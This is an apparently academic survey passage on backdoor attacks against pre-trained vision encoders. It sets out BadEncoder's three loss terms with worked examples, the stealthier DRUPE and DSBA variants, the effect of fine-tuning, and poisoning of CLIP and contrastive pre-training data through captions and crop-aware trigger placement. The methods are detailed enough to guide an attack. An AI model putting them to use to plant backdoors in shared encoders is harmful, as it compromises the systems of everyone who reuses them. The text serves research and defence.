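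The attack succeeded on 98% of chosen pictures in skin cancer screening, 97% in face verification and 96% of recordings in speech recognition. The victims' models lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on other inputs. The victims had retrained the whole network, including the feature extractor, which was the measure that defeated the latent backdoor. However, the two results come from different tasks and training settings, and changing a network's answer for one picture is much easier than changing it for every picture with a trigger.

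### Choosing the target after the victim has trained

The latent attack requires the attacker to pick the target class before publishing the teacher. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, removed this requirement. They trained a second network, the generator $G$, which turns a picture of any target $X'$ into a small trigger. The attacker trains the generator and the feature extractor $F$ together to minimise

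$$(1-\alpha)\,L\big[C(F(X)),\,Y\big] + \alpha\, L\big[C(F(W[X,\,G(X')])),\,Y'\big]$$

Here $C$ is the original classifier on top of the extractor, $W$ stamps the trigger at a random place on another picture $X$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are the labels of the two pictures. The first term keeps clean pictures in their own classes. The second trains the extractor to treat a stamped picture as the class its trigger was made from, so that, for example, a dog picture with a trigger made from a cat picture is treated as a cat. Because the training targets come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the extractor has to learn to treat the trigger as a description of the picture's content. The attacker can then make triggers for classes that weren't in the training data.

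The victim in the main test used the convolutional layers of a backdoored VGG16 network to classify five kinds of flower. Clean accuracy was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% using layers from a clean network, and the attack succeeded 38.15% of the time. The clean network gave the target label to 3.14% of the same triggered pictures, so the backdoor had an effect, though the attack usually failed. When the victim also retrained the convolutional layers, clean accuracy rose to 95.24% and the attack success rate fell to 18.20%. Faster retraining removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy somewhat.

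The success rate is lower partly because the task is harder. The trigger has to carry enough information to identify the target, and the extractor has to decode it, whereas Yao and colleagues' trigger always indicates the same person.

### What later attacks on encoders added

Jia and colleagues call BadEncoder the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. The claim is fair if it means encoders trained without labels, but several parts of the idea were older. By 2019, researchers had shown that an altered feature extractor could compromise a classifier whose owner trained it honestly, and that the attacker didn't need the owner's data. Yao and colleagues had matched the features of triggered pictures to those of a target class, sometimes using only one picture of that class.

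| Attack | What activates it | Data for planting it | When the attacker picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reuse | One chosen input or a noisy copy | That input and one reference input | Before publishing |
| Latent backdoor | A trigger optimised for one class | Labelled pictures of the target and other classes | Before publishing |
| Programmable trojan | A trigger generated from a target picture | The labelled data of the original task | At the time of the attack |
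| BadEncoder | A trigger of the attacker's choice | Unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture | Before publishing |

These attacks differ most clearly from encoder poisoning in their need for labels. The latent backdoor and the programmable trojan both use a classification loss to keep the altered network accurate, so they need a classifier and labelled pictures to train it on. An encoder trained without labels has no classes, so Jia and colleagues instead require the altered encoder to give clean, unlabelled pictures nearly the same feature vectors as the original encoder did.

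BadEncoder also lets the attacker choose the trigger's colours, and it is designed to backdoor classifiers for several different tasks through one encoder. The latent attack handled several targets, but only within one task. BadEncoder also covers zero-shot classifiers, whereas the three earlier attacks assume the victim trains a new classifier on labelled examples.

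## BadEncoder: changing the weights of a pre-trained encoder

The latent backdoor starts from a teacher classifier and labelled pictures, whereas BadEncoder works on an encoder that has no classes. Jia and colleagues posted the attack in 2021 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. The attacker changes a clean encoder's weights until every picture with the trigger gets nearly the same feature vector as one chosen picture of, say, a truck. If a company then uses this encoder and its own clean pictures to build a classifier that recognises trucks, the classifier will also classify pictures with the trigger as trucks.

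### What the attacker has

The attacker needs a clean encoder that they have trained or downloaded. They also need a set of unlabelled pictures, called the shadow dataset, and at least one picture of the target class, called the reference input. For a backdoor that makes a classifier label traffic signs as stop signs, the reference input could be a photograph of a stop sign from the internet.

The attacker never sees the data for the downstream classifier and can't interfere with its training. The reference input isn't one of the victim's training pictures. But the attacker has to guess what the encoder's users will want to classify, because a stop sign backdoor is useless against a classifier with no stop sign class. The attack affects only people who get their encoder from an untrusted source, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

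### Three loss terms

Let $f$ be the clean encoder and $f'$ the altered one. $D$ is the shadow dataset, $r$ is the reference input, and $x \oplus e$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger $e$ stamped on it. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With one trigger and one reference input, the three loss terms are

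$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Each term has a minus sign, so a lower loss means a higher similarity. $L_0$ makes triggered pictures resemble the reference input, $L_1$ keeps the reference input's features as they were in the clean encoder, and $L_2$ does the same for ordinary pictures. The attacker minimises

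$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

Jia and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 1. They started from the clean encoder's weights and ran gradient descent for 200 passes through the shadow dataset.

Suppose the encoder's feature vectors have only two numbers, and the shadow dataset contains a picture of a dog.

| Picture | Clean encoder | Altered encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reference truck | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
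| Dog | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Dog with trigger | (1.4, 4.8) | (4.8, 1.4) |

All these vectors have length 5. Before the attack, the cosine similarity between the triggered dog and the truck is $(1.4\times5 + 4.8\times0)/(5\times5) = 0.28$. The other two similarities are 1, because the encoder hasn't changed yet, so the loss is $-0.28-1-1=-2.28$. In the altered encoder, the triggered dog's similarity to the truck is $24/25 = 0.96$. The vectors for the truck and the plain dog haven't changed, so the loss is $-2.96$, close to the minimum of $-3$.

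A company downloads the altered encoder, freezes it, and trains a classifier on clean, correctly labeled pictures to tell trucks from birds. Suppose the classifier learns to compute the score for "truck" by subtracting the second feature from the first. It then converts this score into a probability.

| Picture | Features | Score for truck | Probability of truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference truck | (5, 0) | 5 | 99.3% |
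| Bird | (1, 4) | −3 | 4.7% |
| Bird with trigger, clean encoder | (2, 4) | −2 | 11.9% |
| Bird with trigger, altered encoder | (4.8, 1.4) | 3.4 | 96.8% |

The trigger works on this bird even though the attacker has never seen it, because the attacker stamped the trigger on every picture in the shadow dataset. The encoder has therefore learned to produce truck-like features whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the picture shows.

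### Removing one term at a time

Jia and colleagues tested how much each term contributes by leaving it out. They had trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 without labels, and the downstream task was classifying STL10 images, with "truck" as the target class.

| Term left out | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ (triggered pictures resemble the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
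| $L_1$ (the reference keeps its features) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ (clean pictures keep their features) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

With the clean encoder, the classifier put 10.38% of triggered pictures in the target class, so leaving out $L_0$ or $L_2$ removed the backdoor's effect completely.

The result for $L_0$ is expected, because no other term connects the trigger to the truck. Without $L_1$, the encoder in the example could lower the loss by leaving the triggered dog at (1.4, 4.8) and moving the reference truck there. The two pictures would then have identical features, but the classifier would label both as birds. The success rate without $L_1$ was still 59.15%, perhaps because $L_2$ keeps the features of ordinary pictures in place, which makes it harder to move one truck far.

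$L_2$ is meant to protect clean accuracy, but the attack also fails without it. The encoder could satisfy the other two terms by giving every picture the features (5, 0), and a classifier can't learn anything from identical vectors. The encoder trained without $L_2$ didn't go that far, since its classifier still had an accuracy of 50.08%. Jia and colleagues attribute the attack's low success rate to this less accurate classifier misclassifying the reference input.

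### Results on three downstream tasks

The main experiments used two encoders, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on STL10, and tested each on three other data sets. The pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and the trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the bottom right corner, which covered 9.8% of the picture.

| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | Triggered pictures in target class, clean encoder | Same, altered encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Same, altered encoder |
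|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| STL10 | German traffic signs | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
| STL10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |

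The backdoor accounts for about 96 percentage points of the attack success rate on traffic signs with the CIFAR-10 encoder, but only about 62 points on house numbers, where the clean classifier already tended to predict the target digit.

Clean accuracy hardly changed on most tasks, but it rose by more than ten percentage points on house numbers. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for this noisy data set, in which many pictures have distracting digits at the sides. A user who compared the two encoders on house numbers would prefer the one with the backdoor. The attack also preserved accuracy on tasks it didn't target. For example, the encoder with a backdoor for traffic signs had 75.94% accuracy on STL10, compared with 76.14% for the clean encoder.

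A 9.8% trigger is large compared with the 4% square in the latent attack, but most of these tasks didn't need one that big. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, a 3-by-3 square (0.9% of the picture) was enough for a high success rate on house numbers, and a 5-by-5 square (2.4%) was enough on STL10. Traffic signs needed the full 10-by-10 square with that encoder but only a 3-by-3 square with the STL10 encoder, so the minimum size depends on both the encoder and the task.

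The shadow dataset doesn't have to come from the encoder's training data, so an attacker who has only downloaded the encoder can use other images. Jia and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 encoder with 10,000 pictures of food. The success rates were 98.15% on STL10, 93.27% on traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers. When they used 10,000 of the encoder's training pictures instead, a fifth of the full set, the rates were between 98.19% and 99.55%.

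Jia and colleagues also varied how the victim trains the classifier. The size of its hidden layers made almost no difference. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced the attack's success rate on STL10 from 99.73% to 93.96%, the largest drop in these tests.

### Several targets in one encoder

One encoder can contain backdoors for several tasks. The attacker chooses a different trigger and reference input for each, and the loss averages over all of them. Jia and colleagues attacked all three downstream tasks of the CIFAR-10 encoder at once, with a white square in the bottom right corner for traffic signs, a green one in the top left for house numbers, and a purple one in the middle for STL10. The success rate was 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two tasks. Only the rate on traffic signs was lower than when each task was attacked separately. Compared with the clean encoder, clean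 accuracy was 0.4 points lower on STL10, 1.1 points higher on traffic signs and 11.2 points higher on house numbers.

The attack also worked with three targets within one task. On STL10, the three squares made the classifier label pictures as "airplane", "horse" and "truck", with success rates of at least 99.73%.

### Google's encoder and CLIP

The encoders in these experiments were small, and Jia and colleagues had trained them themselves. They also attacked two published encoders, one that Google had trained on ImageNet and the image encoder of CLIP. For Google's encoder, the shadow dataset was 1% of ImageNet, or about 12,800 pictures, and the trigger covered 5% of the picture. For CLIP, the shadow dataset was the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, one for every 8,000 image–text pairs that OpenAI had used to train CLIP.

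| Encoder and classifier | Task | Clean accuracy, before and after | Target class with clean encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 76.53%, 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| Google, trained classifier | STL10 | 95.66%, 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| Google, trained classifier | House numbers | 72.55%, 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.36%, 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
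| CLIP, trained classifier | STL10 | 97.09%, 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | House numbers | 70.60%, 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.83%, 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.60%, 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.73%, 11.16% | 53.55% | 100% |

Unlike conventional attacks, BadEncoder also works on zero-shot classifiers, because they depend on the image encoder. The attacker doesn't change the text encoder, so the vector for "A photo of a truck" stays the same. $L_1$ keeps the vector of the reference truck picture the same too. If CLIP matched that picture to the sentence before the attack, it should still do so afterwards, and it will also match triggered pictures to the sentence.

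The zero-shot result on STL10 is much stronger evidence than the one on house numbers. The STL10 classifier was accurate, and the attack's success rate rose from 10.08% to 99.96%. On house numbers, the clean classifier was too inaccurate to be useful. It was right 11.73% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and it already gave the target digit to more than half of the triggered pictures.

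It also lost the most clean accuracy in the table, at 1.8 points. This is probably because a zero-shot classifier's sentence vectors are fixed, so it cannot adapt to small changes in the encoder's features as a trained classifier can.

### The reference input has to be recognisable

The attacker only makes the encoder give triggered pictures feature vectors similar to that of the reference input. The victim's classifier then determines which label the reference input gets. If it mislabels that input, it will probably give every triggered picture the same wrong label.

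Suppose the attacker in the worked example had picked an unusual photograph of a truck, with the features (2, 3). Its score would be −1, so the classifier would call it a bird. Even if the attack worked perfectly, it would give triggered pictures bird-like features.

Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet, one at a time, as reference inputs for STL10.

| Reference input | Attack success rate |
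|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | 11.64% |
| Truck 2 | 0.23% |
| All three together | 99.24% |

The classifier recognised only the first of these trucks. The rate for the last one is far below the clean encoder's 10.38%, so the trigger clearly had an effect. With the trigger added, the classifier presumably put nearly all the pictures in whatever class it had mistaken that truck for.

The main results depend on the choice of reference input. Jia and colleagues state that they assume the classifier recognises this input, and they used Truck 0 for the 99.73% in the main table. An attacker can't check whether the victim's classifier recognises the reference input, but they could train a similar classifier and test candidate pictures on it.

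Using several reference inputs is the simpler precaution. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier classifies at least one of them correctly. Their evidence is a single set of three pictures. The loss doesn't guarantee this result, because $L_0$ rewards similarity to all the reference inputs equally, including those the classifier misclassifies.

### Comparison with the latent backdoor

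Jia and colleagues adapted the latent backdoor to self-supervised encoders by building a teacher classifier on top of the encoder. They gave the attacker the same single reference input as in BadEncoder, plus 10% or 50% of the labelled test pictures from the other classes of the victim's task. They measured success on the remaining test pictures.

| Task | Clean encoder | Latent backdoor, 10% of test pictures | Latent backdoor, 50% of test pictures | BadEncoder |
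|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.79% | 7.14% | 12.63% | about 99% |
| House numbers | 37.53% | 0.19% | 24.16% | about 99% |
| STL10 | 10.38% | 9.63% | 12.77% | above 99% |

The latent backdoor did little better than no backdoor, and on house numbers it did worse. Jia and colleagues attribute BadEncoder's better results to optimising the encoder directly, whereas the latent attack works through a teacher classifier.

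The comparison puts the latent attack at a disadvantage by giving it only one picture of the target class, whereas Yao and colleagues mostly used about 50. But their tests with a single picture had average success rates of 46.6% to 92.4%, so the shortage of pictures can't fully explain the attack's poor result here. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, left the latent attack out of their experiments because it had performed poorly in their own evaluation. The attack seems to be weak on encoders of this kind, though the table exaggerates BadEncoder's advantage over an attacker with plenty of pictures.

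### Making triggered features look ordinary

BadEncoder moves all triggered pictures to almost the same point in feature space. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one altered encoder, the average cosine similarity between two triggered pictures was 0.99, compared with 0.27 between two clean ones. The triggered pictures also lay well outside the region of clean pictures, and the distance between the two groups was 14 times that between two random groups of clean pictures. Anyone who compares feature vectors could notice either anomaly.

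Tao and colleagues' own attack, DRUPE, tries to remove both. It brings triggered pictures back into the normal region by minimising the sliced Wasserstein distance between their features and those of clean pictures, which compares the two groups along many randomly chosen directions. Suppose that, along one direction, three clean pictures have the values 1, 2 and 3, and three triggered pictures all have the value 8. Pairing the values in order gives differences of 7, 6 and 5, so the distance along that direction is $\sqrt{(49+36+25)/3} \approx 6.1$. If the attack moves all three triggered pictures to 2, the distance falls to $\sqrt{(1+0+1)/3} \approx 0.8$.

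Training could also reduce this distance by moving all the encoder's features closer together, including the clean ones, which would make the encoder less useful. DRUPE therefore divides the distance by the spread of the clean features.

In the example, the three triggered pictures are now in the middle of the clean ones but still share a single value. To spread them out, DRUPE makes 50 randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each reference input and pulls each triggered picture towards the nearest copy. It also adds a penalty for similarity between triggered pictures.

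The two attacks had these averages over nine combinations of encoder and task:

| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.01% | 97.65% |
| Clean accuracy | 81.31% | 80.52% |
| Similarity between triggered pictures | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Similarity between clean pictures | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Distance between triggered and clean pictures, relative to clean spread | 12.27 | 0.77 |

DRUPE made the triggered features far less conspicuous and lowered the success rate by only 1.4 points. The drop was larger on zero-shot CLIP, where DRUPE succeeded 91.37% of the time, compared with 99.53% for BadEncoder.

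The choice of reference inputs mattered less for DRUPE than in Jia and colleagues' truck test, perhaps because it used three by default. In five runs with randomly selected reference inputs, the average success rate was 96.31%. When Tao and colleagues chose three pictures whose features were unusual for their class, it was 68.23%.

Reviewers objected that the paper relied on an older training method and older network designs. Tao and colleagues ran one test on a vision transformer with a more recent training method, and the success rate was 84.00%. That is still high, but it suggests that the averages in the table may not carry over to current encoders.

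### Making the trigger hard to see

DRUPE hides the triggered features but still uses a visible patch. Faint triggers that work well on classifiers tend to fail on self-supervised encoders. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, attribute this to augmentation, because a faint trigger can look much like the random crops and colour changes that the encoder learns to ignore during self-supervised training. They therefore optimised their trigger to be distinct from these changes.

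Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, go further and make a different faint trigger for each picture. The input-aware attack on classifiers did the same with a generator network, though its triggers were visible. DSBA trains a generator and an encoder in alternation, with a separate loss for each:

- The encoder's loss pulls triggered pictures towards the target features and keeps clean features in place, as in BadEncoder. It also keeps the overall distribution of triggered features close to the clean one and penalises visible differences between the original and triggered pictures.
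- The generator's loss rewards triggers that bring each picture close to the target features. It penalises changes that are visible, abrupt, or larger than a set limit, typically 8 levels out of 255.

DSBA aggregates its target features over several reference inputs, so it doesn't depend on a single picture. The attacker is the organisation that trains the encoder. It controls that whole process but knows nothing about the victim's training.

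Across nine combinations of encoder and task, DSBA succeeded 93.14% to 99.67% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the clean encoder's. Wang and colleagues also adapted WaNet's warp to encoders, but it succeeded only 3.95% to 16.43% of the time, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded 71.43% to 87.16% of the time.

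DSBA's faint trigger works almost as often as BadEncoder's white square. On the six combinations that also appear in Jia and colleagues' main experiments, BadEncoder's success rate averaged 98.1% and DSBA's averaged 96.1%. The two-point gap is approximate because the figures come from different papers with somewhat different settings.

The visual difference is much larger. Wang and colleagues' figures for the noise each trigger adds to a picture correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 50 levels per pixel for BadEncoder and less than 4 for DSBA. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical to the original, BadEncoder scored 0.82 and DSBA 0.99. Unlike the test of WaNet with 40 participants, these computed measures don't show how many people would notice the trigger.

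When Wang and colleagues removed the term that aligns the distributions of triggered and clean features, the success rate hardly changed, going from 99.67% to 99.51%. As with DRUPE, an attacker loses very little by making triggered features look normal, so their odd position in BadEncoder was a side effect of the method, not a requirement. But an attacker who uses DSBA has to run each picture through the generator first, which they can't do to a scene in front of a camera. A white square could be added to the scene as a sticker.

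### When the user retrains the encoder

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the victim trains only the downstream classifier and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning the encoder as well can destroy the backdoor. Sha and colleagues attacked an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with BadEncoder and then fine-tuned the whole network on STL10. After a single pass through the training data, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 12.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance. They call fine-tuning a zero-cost defence because many users do it anyway.

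A backdoor in a classifier can last longer. Sha and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained classifier that had a BadNets backdoor, and after 100 passes the attack still succeeded 22.1% of the time. The difference may arise because BadEncoder ties the trigger to the features of one reference input rather than directly to a class, and fine-tuning on clean pictures can move the target class away from those features. The same thing probably happened to the latent backdoor when retraining the student model changed the layer that the backdoor depended on.

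Other tests found that more of the backdoor survived.

| Attack and task | Success with frozen encoder | Success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL10 (Sha and colleagues) | 99.8% | 12.7% | not given here |
| DRUPE, STL10 (Tao and colleagues) | 96.72% | 48.55% | 74.43%, 76.18% |
| DRUPE, traffic signs (Tao and colleagues) | 97.22% | 81.15% | 80.35%, 75.36% |

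DRUPE may be more durable than BadEncoder, but differences in fine-tuning strength could also explain the gap. Sha and colleagues found that large learning rates remove backdoors quickly, while small ones preserve accuracy. The three results come from different settings, so they can't separate the two explanations. They show that a user can't assume the backdoor is gone just because every weight has changed.

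Researchers also disagree about how many users fine-tune the whole encoder. Sha and colleagues describe it as common and recommended practice, while Tao and colleagues think it is becoming less likely because encoders now have so many parameters that most users lack the resources to retrain them. Both can be right about different users. Fine-tuning a small network on 5,000 pictures takes seconds on a modern graphics processor, but the owner of a zero-shot classifier does no training that could remove the backdoor.

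Some attackers have tried to make backdoors that survive fine-tuning. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) presents backdoors that pass from a pre-trained vision model to several kinds of downstream task, but reports that full fine-tuning on the user's own data can remove them. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) describes TransTroj, an attack designed to be more durable. It makes the features of triggered and clean pictures indistinguishable, and it clearly outperformed earlier attacks that don't depend on the user's task in tests on four pre-trained models, including CLIP, and six downstream tasks. Jin and colleagues' attack even relies on fine-tuning to activate its backdoor.

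## Poisoned pre-training data

BadEncoder's attacker needs a copy of the encoder to alter. An attacker without one may still be able to put pictures on websites where an encoder's developers collect their training data. BadNets also added pictures to the training data, but it relied on false labels. Pre-training data has no class labels to falsify, so the attacker has to exploit how the encoder learns without labels.

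### The contrastive loss

CLIP and many image-only encoders learn with a contrastive loss, which draws the feature vectors of matching items together and pushes those of other items apart. In CLIP, a picture matches its own caption. For a batch of $N$ pictures $a_1,\dots,a_N$ with captions $b_1,\dots,b_N$, the loss for picture $a_i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{\exp\big(s(f(a_i),\,g(b_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(f(a_i),\,g(b_k))/\tau\big)}$$

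Here $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder and $s$ is cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in similarity affects the loss. CLIP also computes the same loss in the other direction, comparing each caption with all the images.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, showing a dog, a truck and a cat, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The picture of the dog has these similarities to the three captions:

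| Caption | Similarity | $\exp(\text{similarity}/0.5)$ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 0.6 | 3.32 | 57.6% |
| "a truck on a motorway" | 0.1 | 1.22 | 21.2% |
| "a cat on a sofa" | 0.1 | 1.22 | 21.2% |

The loss is $-\ln 0.576 = 0.55$. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0, the correct caption's share rises to 75.2% and the loss falls to 0.29.

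Now suppose an attacker supplies the dog picture with a patch in its corner and pairs it with the truck caption, while the dog caption belongs to someone else's picture. The loss for the attacker's picture is $-\ln 0.212 = 1.55$. Training reduces it by moving the picture towards the truck caption and away from the dog caption. The encoder could memorise a single pair like this. But if many different pictures share the patch and have captions about trucks, the captions act as false labels, and the patch is the only thing that reliably predicts them.

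### Triggered pictures with chosen captions

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tests this attack on an open-source version of CLIP. The attacker picks a target such as "basketball" and collects captions from the training set that contain the word. The attacker then pairs each caption with a different picture that has a small checkerboard patch. Some captions are misleading (one describes a hoop outside a country house), but most fit the target well enough.

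The attacker can't control which encoder changes. The loss falls if the image encoder moves the picture towards the caption, but it also falls if the text encoder moves the caption towards the picture, which would leave the image encoder without a backdoor. Carlini and Terzis therefore use many different captions. The text encoder would have to move all of them, whereas the image encoder only has to respond to the patch.

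The encoders were trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned pictures from the web. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate on zero-shot classifiers was about 50%. The patch covered about 0.5% of the picture, and the poison caused no statistically significant drop in clean accuracy. Pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures, so the encoder had learned to group pictures with the patch together whatever they showed.

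A success rate of 50% is far above chance for a classifier with 1,000 classes, but well below BadEncoder's 99%. The backdoor also doesn't always carry over to a classifier trained on the encoder's features. Carlini and Terzis found that a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when a linear classifier trained on the same encoder wasn't, and they left the reason open. Perhaps the poisoned pairs bring triggered pictures close to captions about basketball, but not necessarily close to the real basketball pictures that a trained classifier learns from. The overview *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) is therefore too general when it says the attack makes downstream classifiers associate the trigger with any label the attacker wants.

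Carlini and Terzis contrast their 0.01% poisoning rate with an average of 1% for earlier clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers. On CLIP's 400 million pairs, those rates would mean 40,000 and four million poisoned pictures. But the comparison is inexact, because a picture of a dog with a caption about basketball is closer to a mislabelled image than to clean-label poison. The number of poisoned images, 300, isn't unusually low either, since BadNets and the checkerboard attack needed far fewer on CIFAR-10. The more important difference is that nobody reads the captions in a web-scale data set, so the attacker can use false ones freely.

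The percentage also depends more on the size of the data set than on the difficulty of the attack. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs produced about equally strong backdoors in data sets of 50,000 and three million pairs. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened once the data set had more than a million pairs. This fits the later finding that a fairly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to poison a language model, but three million pairs is still less than 1% of what OpenAI used for CLIP. Larger encoders were easier to attack. The attack never worked on an encoder with one million parameters, worked sometimes with five million, and worked every time with 30 million.

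### Pictures without captions

An encoder trained only on pictures has no captions to learn from. Its training program randomly crops each picture and changes its colours to make two altered copies, or views, which form the matching pair. In methods such as SimCLR, the loss pushes these views away from the views of every other picture in the batch. The attacker can't use a caption to label a picture with the trigger as a truck, so the trigger has to appear together with trucks.

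Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, poisoned the pre-training data in the simplest way, by pasting a patch at a random position on half the training pictures of one class, such as Rottweilers. The patched pictures numbered about 650, or 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features, using clean labelled pictures. The results below are averages over ten target classes. The last column is the share of 4,950 test pictures from other classes, all carrying the patch, that the backdoored model put in the target class.

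| Training method | Triggered pictures wrongly put in target class, clean encoder | Same, backdoored encoder | Share of pictures from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |

The averages combine very different results for individual targets. With BYOL, the share was 74% when the target was a gas mask and 6% when it was a vacuum cleaner. Later papers tend to quote only low figures for this attack, such as "less than 10%", which is right for MoCo v2 but not for the other two methods the attack worked on.

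The attack had almost no effect on Jigsaw and RotNet, two older methods that don't compare two views of a picture. Jigsaw trains an encoder to predict how the pieces of a picture fit together, and RotNet trains it to predict how far a picture has been turned. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that matching the views makes the attack possible. Avoiding such matching would greatly reduce accuracy, though, since classifiers built on the two older encoders were only about 20% accurate, compared with 50% to 60% for the other three.

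### How random cropping weakens the link

A random crop can miss a patch or cut through it. When Saha and colleagues included the trigger in only one of the two views, the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52. If each crop keeps the whole patch half the time, both crops keep it only a quarter of the time, so most of the poisoned pictures would contribute little to the attack in any given pass through the data.

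The attack also needs enough poisoned images to make up for this waste. MoCo v2 produced 1,683 false positives at a poisoning rate of 1%, but at 0.05%, or about 65 images, it produced hardly more than a clean encoder did.

Even when both views contain the patch, they usually also contain parts of the dog, so the encoder can match dog with dog and patch with patch without strongly linking the two. Of two later attacks, CorruptEncoder arranges the picture so that the crops separate the trigger from the object, while CTRL uses a trigger that cropping can't remove.

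CorruptEncoder comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. The attacker cuts an object of the target class out of a photograph and pastes it onto an unrelated background, next to the trigger. If one crop contains only the object and the other contains only the trigger, the loss pulls their feature vectors together. The probability of such a pair, averaged over crop sizes $s$ up to the largest possible size $S$, is

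$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the first crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2$ is the probability that the second contains the whole trigger and none of the object.

Suppose the background is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The object fills the left half, and a 20-pixel square trigger is in the middle of the right half. A 50-pixel square crop can start anywhere from 0 to 150 pixels across and from 0 to 50 down. It lies inside the object if it starts at most 50 pixels across, so $p_1 = 50/150 = 1/3$. It contains the whole trigger and none of the object if it starts between 110 and 140 pixels across and between 10 and 40 down, so $p_2 = (30/150)\times(30/50) = 0.12$. The product is 0.04, or 0.08 if either crop can be the one inside the object. If the trigger were in the bottom right corner instead, only a crop exactly in that corner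 would contain all of it, so $p_2$ would be almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for this layout, the object is best placed at the edge and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. They found numerically that the background should be about twice as wide as the object, and the success rate in their experiments was also highest at that width. When they trained encoders without random cropping, the attack succeeded only 2% of the time, which supports their explanation, although clean accuracy also fell from 61.2% to 31.1%.

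This seems to contradict the test in which a trigger in only one view had little effect. The results probably differ because the triggered view in that test still showed part of the dog, so the encoder could match the two views without using the trigger. In CorruptEncoder, the view with the trigger shows nothing else that matches the object.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, an attack whose trigger fills the whole picture, so almost any crop contains some of it. The attacker strengthens certain frequencies in the picture's colour information, which adds a faint repeating pattern. The pattern is hard to see because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour than in brightness. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the poisoned pictures all belong to the target class.

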